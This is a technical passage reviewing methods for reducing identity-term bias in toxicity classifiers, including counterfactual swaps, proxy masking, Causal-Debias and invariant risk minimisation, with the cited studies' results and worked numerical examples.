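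Ignoring asymmetric pairs can make a classifier miss more toxic comments. Garg and colleagues trained convolutional networks on Wikipedia comments with a penalty for scoring a comment differently from the same comment with its identity term swapped. With the strongest penalty, the average score difference for toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.004. The new model missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the ordinary model had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of them had an asymmetric counterfactual. It caught 20 that the ordinary model had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual.

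Applying the penalty only to harmless comments did not solve this. The difference on toxic comments still fell below 0.03, because training had pushed the vectors for different identity terms close together, and these networks use the same word vectors in every comment. BERT might keep the two cases further apart because its vectors depend on the surrounding words, but this experiment did not include BERT.

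A classifier can give two sentences the same score and be wrong about both. When Garg and colleagues replaced every identity term with a single placeholder, the score for "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.61, and the score for "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

Davani and colleagues tried to exclude asymmetric pairs automatically, using the GPT-2 likelihood filter that Bauer and colleagues later used. They then fine-tuned BERT with the same kind of penalty. On posts from the social network Gab, F1 for hate was 73.3% both with the filter and without debiasing, and 70.0% when they paired non-hateful posts with all their swaps. On posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, it was 82.0% with the filter, 78.5% without debiasing and 77.6% with all swaps.

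The filter also reduced the spread in false positive rates across groups on harmless news sentences, from 6.6 to 2.4 points for the Gab model and from 11.5 to 2.0 for the Stormfront model. But replacing identity terms with random words gave almost the same spread (2.7 and 1.6), so these figures are weak evidence for the filter itself.

Likelihood is only a rough guide to meaning. Human judges chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence's hatefulness and likelihood, and they agreed with GPT-2 in 63% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The filter can detect stereotyped abuse because GPT-2 has learned stereotypes. But those stereotypes could also make it reject swaps of a harmless sentence such as "The Muslim man denied any link to terrorism", where equal treatment matters most.

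### Changing a word and changing a person's group

Replacing a word is a well-defined operation, but changing the group a person belongs to is not, because religion or race affects much of a person's life. For example, a word swap can change "Muslim" to "Christian" in "As a Muslim woman, I took off my headscarf at the airport". If the writer had grown up Christian, she might never have worn a headscarf, and in that case she would have written a different comment or none.

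Garg and colleagues limit their claims to words, citing doubts among social scientists that anyone can meaningfully change a person's race while holding everything else fixed. Feder and colleagues report the same dispute and a proposal to study observable stand-ins such as names.

An editor can change every reference to the group. Fryer and colleagues used a large language model for this, and in one comment it changed "headscarves" to "yarmulkes" and "Muslim woman" to "Jewish man". A simple list of religious names would not produce this edit. Word swaps often leave the topic unchanged. In a sample of 20 comments about transgender people, only 42% of the swapped versions no longer referred to the group. "Cisgender athletes", for example, still evokes the debate about transgender athletes. A classifier that passes a word-swap test may therefore still be influenced by words like "headscarf"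 or "mosque".

### Which independence condition to test

If swapped texts are unreliable, a developer might look for signs of the same property in ordinary data. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out what those signs would be. Let $Z$ be something that should not affect the prediction, here the group a comment mentions, and let $X(z)$ be the text that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$, with everything else unchanged. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

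$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Each text exists in only one version, so ordinary data cannot directly show the effect of changing an identity word. Veitch and colleagues proved that a classifier whose predictions don't change with the identity word must satisfy an independence condition that ordinary data can test, and that the condition depends on how the labels arose.

| Origin of the labels | Necessary condition | In moderation terms |
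|---|---|---|
| The label causes the text, as when people write sentences to fit a label | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ | Equal error rates for all groups |
| The text causes the label, and a confounder links group and label | $f(X) \perp Z$ | Equal share of comments flagged for all groups |
| The text causes the label, and the choice of data creates a purely spurious link | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ | Equal error rates for all groups |

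Demographic parity means flagging comments about each group at the same rate, and equalised odds means having the same error rates for each group. The two usually conflict. If 300 of 1,000 comments about group A are toxic and 100 of 1,000 about group B are, a perfect classifier flags 300 and 100, with no errors for either group. To flag 200 in each group, it would have to miss at least 100 toxic comments about group A and flag at least 100 harmless ones about group B.

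Feder and colleagues treat content moderation as a case where the text causes the label, because annotators read a comment and then judge it. If the identity word and the label are confounded, that points to flagging comments at equal rates with and without the word. But many hate speech datasets are collected through keyword searches, which introduces a selection effect, and the proof does not cover selection and confounding together.

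The proof also assumes that the part of the text unaffected by $Z$ is statistically independent of $Z$, which Veitch and colleagues call their main limitation. The assumption probably fails in abuse data, because hostile language and the names of some groups occur together. Causal-Debias includes the same dependence in its graph as a link between $C$ and $N$. A classifier that used only $C$ would then flag more comments about the groups that people attack most, and forcing it to flag comments about every group at the same rate would discard real evidence of abuse. Equal error rates are a safer target for moderation, since a perfect classifier would achieve them. But under this graph, ignoring identity terms does not guarantee equal error rates either.

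Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other, and the choice affected the model's predictions. In one test, the model used a review to predict whether an Amazon product was tagged "Clothing", and was meant to ignore the review's sentiment. The label causes the text in this case, because the product type influences what reviewers write. The penalty that matched this causal structure made predictions less sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives, while the mismatched penalty made them more sensitive.

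In another test, with an artificial spurious cue, the matching penalty reduced the share of flipped predictions to 1.4%. The other penalty reduced it to no lower than 2.8%, and achieved low sensitivity only when accuracy was very low. Neither test involved identity terms.

Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a classifier could raise the scores of some comments when the group changes and lower the scores of others by the same amount. The groups would then look equal overall even though the classifier scores individual comments differently depending on the group.

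### Subtracting a word's direct effect

Some methods keep part of the identity word's influence. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, treat a word's effect in context as useful and its effect on its own as misleading. They train a model to capture both effects, then subtract the misleading one when the model makes a prediction.

Their classifier has three branches that share one encoder. The word branch reads only the words in the text that appear on a list of identity terms, slurs and swear words. The sentence branch reads the whole text, and the combined branch reads the text together with the listed words. Write $b$, $x$ and $e$ for their scores. The model combines them as

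$$S_{e,x,b} = \ln\frac{z}{1+z}, \qquad z = \tanh(e)\,\tanh(x)\,\tanh(b)$$

The total effect compares this score with one in which all three branches receive no input, marked with asterisks. The direct effect of the words is the change when only the word branch receives its input. Subtracting one from the other cancels the empty baseline:

$$\underbrace{(S_{e,x,b} - S_{e^*,x^*,b^*})}_{\text{total effect}} - \underbrace{(S_{e^*,x^*,b} - S_{e^*,x^*,b^*})}_{\text{direct effect}} = S_{e,x,b} - S_{e^*,x^*,b}$$

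The model calculates one score normally and another with the sentence and combined branches fixed at constants, then takes the difference. The following invented values show the result when both constants give $\tanh = 0.5$. All values are positive because the logarithm is defined only for positive $z$.

| | Harmless text, strongly associated word | Harmless text, weakly associated word | Toxic text, strongly associated word |
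|---|---|---|---|
| Word branch, $\tanh(b)$ | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sentence branch, $\tanh(x)$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Combined branch, $\tanh(e)$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Full score | −2.59 | −3.15 | −0.93 |
| Score from the word alone | −1.69 | −2.20 | −1.69 |
| Difference | −0.90 | −0.95 | +0.76 |

For the harmless text, the strongly associated word raises the full score by 0.55 but the final difference by only 0.05. The toxic text still gets a much higher result because the other two branches respond to the rest of the sentence.

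Lu and colleagues tested this on about 12,900 tweets, of which 602 contained a non-offensive identity term such as "gay". All figures are percentages, before and after debiasing:

| Model | Accuracy, all tweets | False positive rate, identity tweets | F1, identity tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 93.53 → 93.75 | 9.22 → 4.10 | 89.29 → 88.54 |
| RoBERTa-base | 94.04 → 94.05 | 8.40 → 2.85 | 90.10 → 85.91 |
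| RoBERTa-large | 94.21 → 94.15 | 10.24 → 3.75 | 89.76 → 86.65 |

False positives fell by more than half and overall accuracy barely changed, but F1 on the identity tweets fell. Fewer false positives alone would have raised it, so the debiased models must have missed more of the toxic tweets that mention these groups. Overall accuracy barely reflects these misses because identity tweets make up less than 5% of the test set.

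The subtraction seems to cause the gain. A version of RoBERTa-base with only the combined branch, and so nothing to subtract, had a false positive rate of 7.64%. The full method also raised weighted F1 from 81.78% to 86.12% on 6,000 artificial sentences from another source.

The false positive rate for slurs and other offensive identity terms fell from about 81% to 71% with RoBERTa-base. Most of the published rates for these terms are consistent with a test set of 14 harmless tweets, so the improvement may reflect a change in one or two tweets.

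The causal graph here describes the classifier, whose inputs a developer can change. The subtraction therefore measures a word's effect on the score, but does not establish whether the word should affect the label. The subtraction also removes only what the word branch has learned, and the sentence branch could learn the same shortcut because it also receives the identity term. Lu and colleagues warn that an incomplete word list could create new bias, and their method does not address dialect.

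### Keeping the mention of a group but not its name

Schäfer and colleagues asked how much detail about the target a toxicity classifier needs. They attached four small classifiers to a BERT encoder. One predicts toxicity. The others predict whether a comment mentions any identity, which of five classes it belongs to (such as religion), and which of 24 identities it is (such as Muslim). Adversarial correction trains the encoder to make some of these predictions harder. With learning rate $\eta$ and losses $J$, the update to the encoder's parameters $\theta$ is

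$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial J_{\text{tox}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda_1 \frac{\partial J_{\text{any}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda_2 \frac{\partial J_{\text{class}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda_3 \frac{\partial J_{\text{identity}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

A positive $\lambda$ removes a given level of detail about identity from the encoder, and a negative $\lambda$ strengthens it. A developer can therefore keep the information that a comment mentions a group while removing the information about which group it is.

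They trained on 100,000 comments, then repeated the training without any comments about religion to see how well each model coped with unfamiliar targets. The scores are F1 for toxicity:

| Encoder training | All training data, all test comments | Trained without religion, other comments | Trained without religion, religious comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Mask words tied to identities | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
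| Remove whether any identity appears | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Remove which identity appears | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Keep whether, remove class and identity | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

In the models trained without religion, removing all information about whether a comment mentions a group lowered scores on other comments by 7 points and did not improve them on religious comments. Removing only the specific identity lowered scores on other comments by 1 point and raised them on religious comments by 2. Masking did worst, though its automatically generated list covered 751 words, including "world" and "europe".

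Schäfer and colleagues trained each model only once, so gains of 1 or 2 points may be due to chance. The correction was also incomplete. In the last model in the table, identities were about as easy to predict from the encoder as in the uncorrected model (F1 of 0.08 against 0.07). A complete correction would remove the information a classifier needs for asymmetric cases, such as the remark about ovens.

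### Questions to settle before intervening

1. What does the label mean? If annotators marked attacks on protected groups, a swap from a protected group to an unprotected one changes the correct answer. If they marked rudeness, it usually does not.

2. Do the planned swaps keep the label? People can label a few hundred swapped comments without knowing which version is the original. They should judge toxic and harmless comments separately, and some of them should belong to the groups named. If none of 300 pairs changes label, the true rate is probably below 1%.

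3. Should the classifier ignore which group a comment mentions, or whether it mentions one at all? Swaps between religions cannot reveal a bias against religion in general. In the tests by Fryer and colleagues, Perspective's toxicity score for harmless comments about Islam fell by 0.08 on average when Christian terms replaced the Islamic ones, and by 0.17 when the terms were deleted, though the two averages cover partly different comments.

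4. How did the comments enter the dataset? Keyword searches, confounders and texts written to order lead to different independence conditions, and a penalty for the wrong one can increase the bias.

5. What happens to pairs that deserve different labels? The developer can leave them out of training or give the swapped version its own label. The same pairs must also come out of any test that expects equal scores, or a classifier will lose marks for correct answers.

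## Causal intervention during fine-tuning

A developer who has decided that identity words should not affect the label can swap, mask or delete those words in the training data. The developer can also add a penalty to the loss when the model does worse on texts about one group than on texts about another. Causal-Debias changes both the data and the loss, but some of its problems also occur with the simpler edits.

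### Swapping identity terms

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds a swapped copy of each training text, with the same label as the original. Suppose 10% of all comments in a training set are toxic, and the set has 1,000 comments with "gay", 60% of them toxic, and 1,000 with "straight", 10% of them toxic. After swaps in both directions, each word appears in 2,000 comments, of which 700 (35%) are toxic. Treating the two words differently no longer lowers the loss, but treating either as evidence of toxicity does, because 35% is far above the average. "Straight", which was neutral before, now raises the log-odds of toxicity by 1.6. A test that swaps one word for the other would not detect this, since both words have the same effect.

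Counterfactual data augmentation makes a classifier treat groups more equally, but it doesn't remove the difference in how the classifier treats comments that mention a group and comments that mention none. Dixon and colleagues reduced that difference by adding harmless texts to the training data.

Bauer and colleagues tested counterfactual training on Dutch hate speech. They took 2,649 posts that contained at least one of 85 group terms and made copies with the terms swapped. They compared four ways of choosing the replacements, which were a dictionary, the GPT-2 likelihood filter, a large language model choosing freely, and the same model using the list. Each method produced between 15,175 and 49,104 swapped posts. They trained BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, on each set and tested the resulting models on ordinary posts and on 34 short templates such as "hug ___" and "destroy ___", filled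 with each of the terms.

| | Original model | After counterfactual training (four versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in prediction between groups, harmless templates | 0.36 | 0.001–0.011 |
| Change in prediction between groups, toxic templates | 0.11 | 0.20–0.32 |
| Difference in error rates between groups (equalised odds) | 0.53 | 0.11–0.36 |
| Accuracy on ordinary posts | 75% | 77–79% |
| Share of offensive posts given that label | 91% | 80–81% |

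Counterfactual training almost eliminated the effect of the group on harmless templates but roughly doubled or tripled it on toxic ones. Terms for ideologies had the largest average increase on toxic templates, from 0.01 to between 0.19 and 0.39. The effect for skin colour instead fell from 0.31 to between 0.11 and 0.27.

Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps added noise. Training may also have made the model less likely to label anything hateful, which would fit the fall in the share of offensive posts it caught. That shift would move harmless templates safely below the threshold for every group, and move toxic templates closer to it, where a change of group can change the label.

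Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the extra training rather than the swaps, and Bauer and colleagues left tests with different amounts of data to future work. They concluded that the language model's swaps might add noise, because F1 was 0.61 with those swaps and 0.79 with the other two sets. But these figures appear to be different kinds of average, since a plain average of the published F1 scores for the four classes of post is between 0.61 and 0.63 for all five models, including the original.

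### Deleting words and masking their companions

In *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce BERT's false positives by replacing every identity word in the training data with the placeholder that BERT uses for hidden words. False positives hardly changed in this test, which used about 96,000 of the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had used.

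Panda and colleagues' explanation is that other words act as proxies for the deleted identity word. After pretraining, BERT already links "gay" with the words that often appear near it. If those words still predict toxicity once "gay" is deleted, the model can learn the same association through them. They cite Steed and colleagues, who found that deletion reduced bias only in models without pretraining.

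Their own method, D-Bias, masks the proxies too. It finds them with normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word $w$ and an identity word $a$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{nPMI}(w;a) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{p(w,a)}{p(w)\,p(a)}}{-\ln p(w,a)}$$

The nPMI is 1 for two words that always occur together, 0 for words that occur independently and −1 for words that never occur together. For example, if $w$ appears in 1% of comments, $a$ in 0.5% and both in 0.1%, they occur together 20 times as often as they would by chance, and their nPMI is 0.43. D-Bias masks every word whose nPMI with any identity word reaches a threshold, which Panda and colleagues chose by accuracy on validation data.

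They compared this with masking 30% of all words at random and with masking each word with a probability that rises with its nPMI. The templates cover 50 identity terms, and the real comments are a held-out part of the Wikipedia data. All figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Words masked in training | Templates: mean false positive rate | Templates: spread across terms | Real comments: mean false positive rate | Real comments: mean accuracy by group |
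|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.31 | 23.89 | 3.55 | 90.68 |
| Identity words only | 7.69 | 24.20 | 3.44 | 90.66 |
| 30% of all words, at random | 7.72 | 23.82 | 4.87 | 90.81 |
| At random, more often if nPMI is high | 5.42 | 20.24 | 3.52 | 90.15 |
| Identity words and strong proxies (D-Bias) | 1.81 | 6.52 | 1.69 | 89.77 |

On the templates, the untreated model flagged nearly every harmless sentence that contained "gay" or "homosexual". D-Bias reduced the rate of these false positives by more than 60% for both words. The rate for "homosexual" fell to about 30%, while Panda and colleagues give two figures for "gay", 18% and 38%. The problem was much smaller on real comments, where the rate for "homosexual" fell from 8.2% to 3.5%.

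Mean accuracy on real comments about these groups fell by 0.9 points even though false positives halved, so the model probably missed more abuse. This may be because some of the proxies D-Bias masks are good evidence of abuse. The words most closely tied to "gay" include "lesbian" and "sexuality", but also slurs, "sucks" and "die". In terms of the causal graph, D-Bias masks part of $C$, which determines the label, along with $N$, which should not affect it.

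Deletion did work on another task, predicting people's occupations from their online biographies. The share of people BERT classified correctly typically differed by 14.5 points between men and women. Masking only the identity words reduced this difference to 10.3 points, random masking to 11.0 and D-Bias to 8.8. A method that reduces gender bias in one task may therefore do little about bias involving the word "gay" in toxicity detection. This matters for Causal-Debias because its published tests did not include toxicity.

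### Causal-Debias step by step

Zhou and colleagues wanted more variety than swapped words can provide, so they added real sentences from other sources. Their method has five steps:

1. The developer supplies two word lists. Attribute words mark a group, such as "he", "she" and "mother". Target words are neutral but attract stereotypes, such as "nurse" and "engineer". The program selects every training sentence that contains a word from either list.

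2. It swaps the attribute words to create counterfactual sentences, as in CDA.

3. It compares these sentences with 183,060 others from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, the television series *Friends* and spoken opinion videos. For each sentence, it adds the $k$ most similar ones, measured by the cosine similarity of their vectors.

4. It treats each group as a separate environment, for example one for men and one for women, and calculates the average loss in each. This average is the group's risk, $R_g$.

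5. It fine-tunes the model on the ordinary task loss plus the mean and variance of the risks.

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \tau\Big(\operatorname{mean}_g R_g + \operatorname{Var}_g R_g\Big)$$

The coefficient $\tau$ sets the weight of the second part. For the loss on each sentence within $R_g$, Zhou and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the prediction into the correct answer. With two labels one unit apart, the distance is the probability that the model gave to the wrong label, so a harmless comment with a 30% predicted probability of being toxic has a loss of 0.30.

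The third step relies on the assumption that similar sentences deserve the same label. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a positive remark about a man who hasn't lost his touch is matched with praise for someone's "impressive intelligence and passion", so the label fits. The assumption is less safe in abuse detection. "I hate how people treat Muslims" and "I hate Muslims" share most of their words, but only the second is hateful. If the program matched them, one would have the wrong label.

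### When unequal groups have the lower loss

The variance term is meant to make the risks equal, but it is weak. Suppose one version of a model has risks of 0.30 and 0.50 for two groups, and another has 0.42 for both:

| | Risk, group A | Risk, group B | Mean | Variance | Mean + variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Equal model | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |

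The unequal model has the lower penalty, although its risk is two-thirds higher for group B than for group A. With two groups, a gap of $d$ adds only $d^2/4$ to the loss, so closing a gap of 0.20 lowers the loss only if the mean rises by less than 0.01. A larger $\tau$ doesn't change this, because it multiplies both the mean and the variance.

The derivatives show what the variance term does during training. If group B has the higher risk, by $d$, then

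$$\frac{\partial(\text{mean}+\text{Var})}{\partial R_A} = \frac{1-d}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial(\text{mean}+\text{Var})}{\partial R_B} = \frac{1+d}{2}$$

With a gap of 0.20, the weights are 0.4 for group A and 0.6 for group B, so reducing group B's risk counts 1.5 times as much as reducing group A's by the same amount. This reweighting is mild, and the ordinary task loss weakens it further.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced a similar penalty with a separate weight for the variance. In the example above, any weight over 2 would give the equal model the lower loss. But a large weight can also lower the loss when the model gets worse for the better-served group. With a weight of 10, raising group A's risk from 0.30 to 0.35 would lower the loss from 0.50 to 0.48, with no benefit to group B.

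Groups with equal risk can also have opposite kinds of error. Suppose each group has 50 harmless and 50 toxic comments. The model confidently flags 20 harmless comments about group A and misses 20 toxic comments about group B, with no other mistakes. Both risks are 0.20, so the variance between them is zero. Group A has a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 0%, while group B has the reverse.

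The same cancellation can hide the shortcut that Causal-Debias is supposed to remove. If a group's name adds 0.2 to the predicted probability of toxicity in every comment, the loss rises by 0.2 on harmless comments and falls by 0.2 on toxic ones. When half the comments are toxic, the group's average risk doesn't change. A developer could avoid this by calculating risk separately for the toxic and harmless comments about each group.

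### What Causal-Debias achieved

Zhou and colleagues measured stereotypes mainly with SEAT, an embedding test on which zero means no measured association. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with Causal-Debias on film-review sentiment (SST-2), grammatical acceptability (CoLA) and question answering (QNLI). The table gives their results for gender, averaged over five runs. Task scores are accuracy, except for CoLA, which is scored by a correlation coefficient multiplied by 100.

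| | SST-2 | CoLA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SEAT | 0.29 → 0.11 | 0.18 → 0.11 | 0.37 → 0.15 |
| BERT, task score | 92.7 → 92.9 | 57.6 → 58.1 | 91.3 → 91.6 |
| ALBERT, SEAT | 0.22 → 0.06 | 0.24 → 0.16 | 0.21 → 0.09 |
| ALBERT, task score | 92.6 → 92.9 | 58.5 → 57.1 | 91.3 → 91.6 |
| RoBERTa, SEAT | 0.41 → 0.09 | 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.48 → 0.06 |
| RoBERTa, task score | 94.8 → 93.9 | 57.6 → 54.1 | 92.8 → 92.9 |

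SEAT fell in every case, and also in all six tests for race. Task scores mostly held up, but RoBERTa lost 3.5 points on CoLA. SST-2 accuracy is slightly harder to interpret because its sentences come from a collection of film reviews that also supplied some of the external sentences.

These results provide little evidence about errors on real decisions. Zhou and colleagues did not report gaps in error rates between groups, even on their own three tasks, and SEAT poorly predicts such gaps in toxicity detection. Zhou and colleagues caution that good scores on SEAT and CrowS-Pairs do not mean that bias has been fully removed, since such tests can show that bias is present but not that it is absent. Evidence on group errors had to come from later independent tests.

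The case for intervening during fine-tuning rests on bias resurgence, Zhou and colleagues' term for the return of stereotypes when someone fine-tunes a debiased model. Auto-Debias, an earlier method that treats the pretrained model, lowered BERT's SEAT score from 0.35 to 0.14, but after fine-tuning the score rose to 0.38 on SST-2, 0.32 on CoLA and 0.24 on QNLI. On SST-2 and CoLA, the debiased model scored worse than ordinary BERT.

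But fine-tuning lowered ordinary BERT's bias score from 0.35 to 0.29 on SST-2 and 0.18 on CoLA, and raised it only to 0.37 on QNLI. It lowered the scores of ALBERT and RoBERTa on all three tasks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and describe fine-tuning itself as an effective way to debias a model. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that fine-tuning can undo earlier debiasing, but not that it generally adds gender stereotypes.

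They also removed parts of the method, on SST-2 only, to see which mattered. Debiasing was weakest when they removed the external sentences but kept the mean-and-variance loss. That version did worse on SEAT than a version with neither, which amounts to CDA. The loss seems to have helped mainly with accuracy, which dropped when they used the external sentences without it. So the external sentences, rather than the causal penalty, may account for much of the fall in SEAT scores.

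*Debiasing Intrinsic Bias and Application Bias Jointly via Invariant Risk Minimization* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a shorter paper by the same group, suggests the same conclusion. It used a version with no variance term, which penalised only the Wasserstein distance between the model's predictions for the task sentences and for the matched external ones. BERT's average SEAT score over the three tasks was 0.13, compared with 0.12 for the full method. The difference was larger for ALBERT (0.17 against 0.10) and RoBERTa (0.15 against 0.11), though the two versions also differ in other ways.

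### How invariant risk minimisation differs

Zhou and colleagues describe their loss as a form of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. IRM looks for features whose relationship with the label is the same in several environments, so that one classifier is the best possible in all of them at once. The practical version multiplies the model's output $f$ by a number $w$ and checks whether moving $w$ away from 1 would lower the risk in any environment $e$:

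$$\min_f \sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R_e(w f)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

If the model is overconfident on one forum and underconfident on another, the derivatives are nonzero, so the penalty is positive. The penalty does not require the risks to be equal across forums.

The difference between the IRM penalty and a variance penalty matters when the environments are the groups themselves. Suppose 60% of comments about gay people are toxic and 10% of comments about straight people are. A model that relied only on the group's name would predict 60% for every comment in the first group and 10% for every comment in the second. Making either prediction more or less confident would not improve it, so the IRM penalty is zero even though the model has learned only the shortcut. A variance penalty would be positive because the cross-entropy risks differ,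 at 0.67 and 0.33.

A variance penalty would also increase if the model were working properly but comments about one group were harder to judge. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that the penalty does not distinguish poor learning from noisy labels, and can therefore make predictions equally bad in every environment. IRM did better in the paper's experiments where the noise varied between environments.

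IRM can detect an identity-word shortcut only if the word predicts toxicity more strongly in one environment than in another, as it might on two different forums. Causal-Debias does not set up its environments this way. Swapping puts a version of every text, with the same label, into each group. This already removes the difference in labels between groups, so an invariance penalty has less to correct.

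### Invariant learning on toxic comments

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, tested IRM on toxicity classification. They used news-site comments collected by Borkan and colleagues to build two training environments for each of four identities. In the first, 80% of toxic comments and 20% of harmless ones mentioned the identity. In the second, the shares were 90% and 10%. They reversed the correlation in the test environment, where 10% of toxic comments and 90% of harmless ones mentioned the identity.

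The study used a fixed BERT-based encoder, without fine-tuning it, to turn each comment into a vector, and trained only a simple classifier on top, with or without the IRM penalty. The last column averages the gaps in false positive and false negative rates between comments that mention the group and comments that don't. All figures are percentages averaged over ten runs, with ordinary training listed first and IRM second.

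| Identity | Accuracy, same correlation as training | Accuracy, correlation reversed | Average error gap, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 → 80.6 | 48.2 → 58.1 | 49.6 → 29.8 |
| Muslim | 84.7 → 81.1 | 48.6 → 57.0 | 48.8 → 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 → 78.7 | 55.7 → 60.5 | 38.2 → 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 → 80.3 | 63.0 → 62.5 | 26.9 → 25.0 |

IRM reduced the error gap for every identity, and by a large margin for three. But an accuracy of 58% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and Adragna and colleagues estimated that a classifier free of the shortcut could reach 80%. They also chose the training settings partly by accuracy on the test environment. A developer who doesn't know how the correlation will change can't do that, and would probably benefit less from IRM.

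To find out which feature IRM had used instead of the identity, they tried representing each comment by the sum of its word vectors and by their mean. The two point in the same direction, but the sum tends to be larger for longer comments. IRM was 62% accurate in the test environment with the sum, but with the mean it was 50% accurate in both the training and test environments, the same as guessing.

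The feature IRM found was therefore probably comment length. Length predicted toxicity about equally well in both training environments, so it passed the test for invariance, but a comment isn't abusive because of its length. Adragna and colleagues warn that the feature might fail on Twitter, which limits the length of posts. Invariance across a few environments is weak evidence that a feature is a reason for the label.

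### Where invariance helps and where it fails

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, found much larger gains. The researchers planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, then reversed them at test time. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine experiments, by 7 to 58 points. On data with the original correlation, it did 2 to 12 points worse because it ignored a cue that still worked. A site would see this loss for as long as its comments resembled the training data.

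They also used the natural correlation between gender and occupation in biographies. The model had to choose between a typically male and a typically female profession. The person's gender matched the profession in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none at test time. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. For attorneys and paralegals, however, it rose only from 8% to 47%, still worse than guessing.

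Actors' names are a closer parallel to identity terms, because a pretrained model already has associations with them. Grunenwald and colleagues added "Morgan Freeman" mostly to positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly to negative ones. A misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points under ordinary training. A moderate IRM penalty reduced the drop to 14.6 points without hurting overall test accuracy. A penalty ten times as strong reduced it to 4.9 points, but overall accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. The 4.9-point figure may understate the effect of misleading names, because effects on positive and negative reviews partly cancelled out.

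In all these experiments, the shortcut varied by design across the environments used for IRM. When the two environments are identical, there is no such variation and IRM works like ordinary training. Grunenwald and colleagues write that earlier tests on naturally occurring environments, such as genres of text, found little or no consistent advantage. On four image benchmarks in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, ordinary training, IRM and the variance penalty all performed about equally well.

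There are theoretical reasons for the mixed record. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed that the practical version of IRM can miss the right invariance even in very simple problems like those that motivated IRM, and can then do worse than ordinary training in new environments. They also found that this version is extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample. This sensitivity is a concern for identity terms, because many of them appear in only a few hundred comments.

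*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) addresses models that combine features non-linearly, as BERT does. In such models, a solution that looks invariant can still fail badly on new data unless the training environments cover the range of misleading features. Causal-Debias has two environments for gender.

Full fine-tuning creates a further difficulty because a large network can fit nearly all its training examples even when it relies on shortcut words. The risk is then close to zero for every group, so the mean risk, its variance across groups and the IRM penalty are also close to zero, and the training objective no longer discourages the shortcut. Adragna and colleagues and Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training only a small classifier on a fixed encoder. Their results may not carry over to a fully fine-tuned BERT, a limitation that Grunenwald and colleagues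 acknowledge in their own work.

*Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that fine-tunes all of BERT and needs neither environments nor word lists. The method compares the vectors from a frozen copy of the pretrained model with those from the fine-tuned one, and uses what they have in common as an estimate of the stable, causal part of the text. A second component summarises low-level cues from the word embeddings. To make a prediction, the model combines the stable part of one text with the low-level cues of 20 others chosen at random and averages the results, so that the text's own surface cues carry less weight.

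In one test, Yu and colleagues inserted website names into reviews so that the name matched the sentiment 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. F1 was 38% with ordinary fine-tuning and 49% with their causal method. Averaging the model's weights from several points in training, which involves no causal assumptions, gave 47%. When the shortcut was altered stop words such as "and" and "the", weight averaging beat the causal method by 60% to 56% on Amazon reviews and 63% to 58% on Yelp reviews. The causal method regained a small lead only when the researchers made the shortcut several times stronger.

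Yu and colleagues present their causal graph as a guide for designing the loss and do not claim that language actually follows it. This is more cautious than Causal-Debias, which depends on identity words actually being non-causal. But they tested their method only on planted shortcuts, so it is unknown whether it would reduce false positives on comments about gay people or Muslims.

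## Attention-entropy regularisation during fine-tuning

Swapping or masking identity words requires a list of them, and Attanasio and colleagues warn that a list that omits important words introduces further bias. Their method, entropy-based attention regularisation (EAR), needs no such list because it trains the model to spread the attention of every token in every text over more of the sentence.

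A model that has memorised a word as a sign of hate can classify a text without using the other words. Attanasio and colleagues treat narrow attention as a symptom of this. If the token "Muslim" draws nearly all its information from itself, its vector will be almost the same in "As a Muslim woman, I agree" as in a threat against Muslims, and will push both texts towards the same label. If the token draws on the surrounding words, its vector will differ between the two texts, and the model can learn to use that difference.

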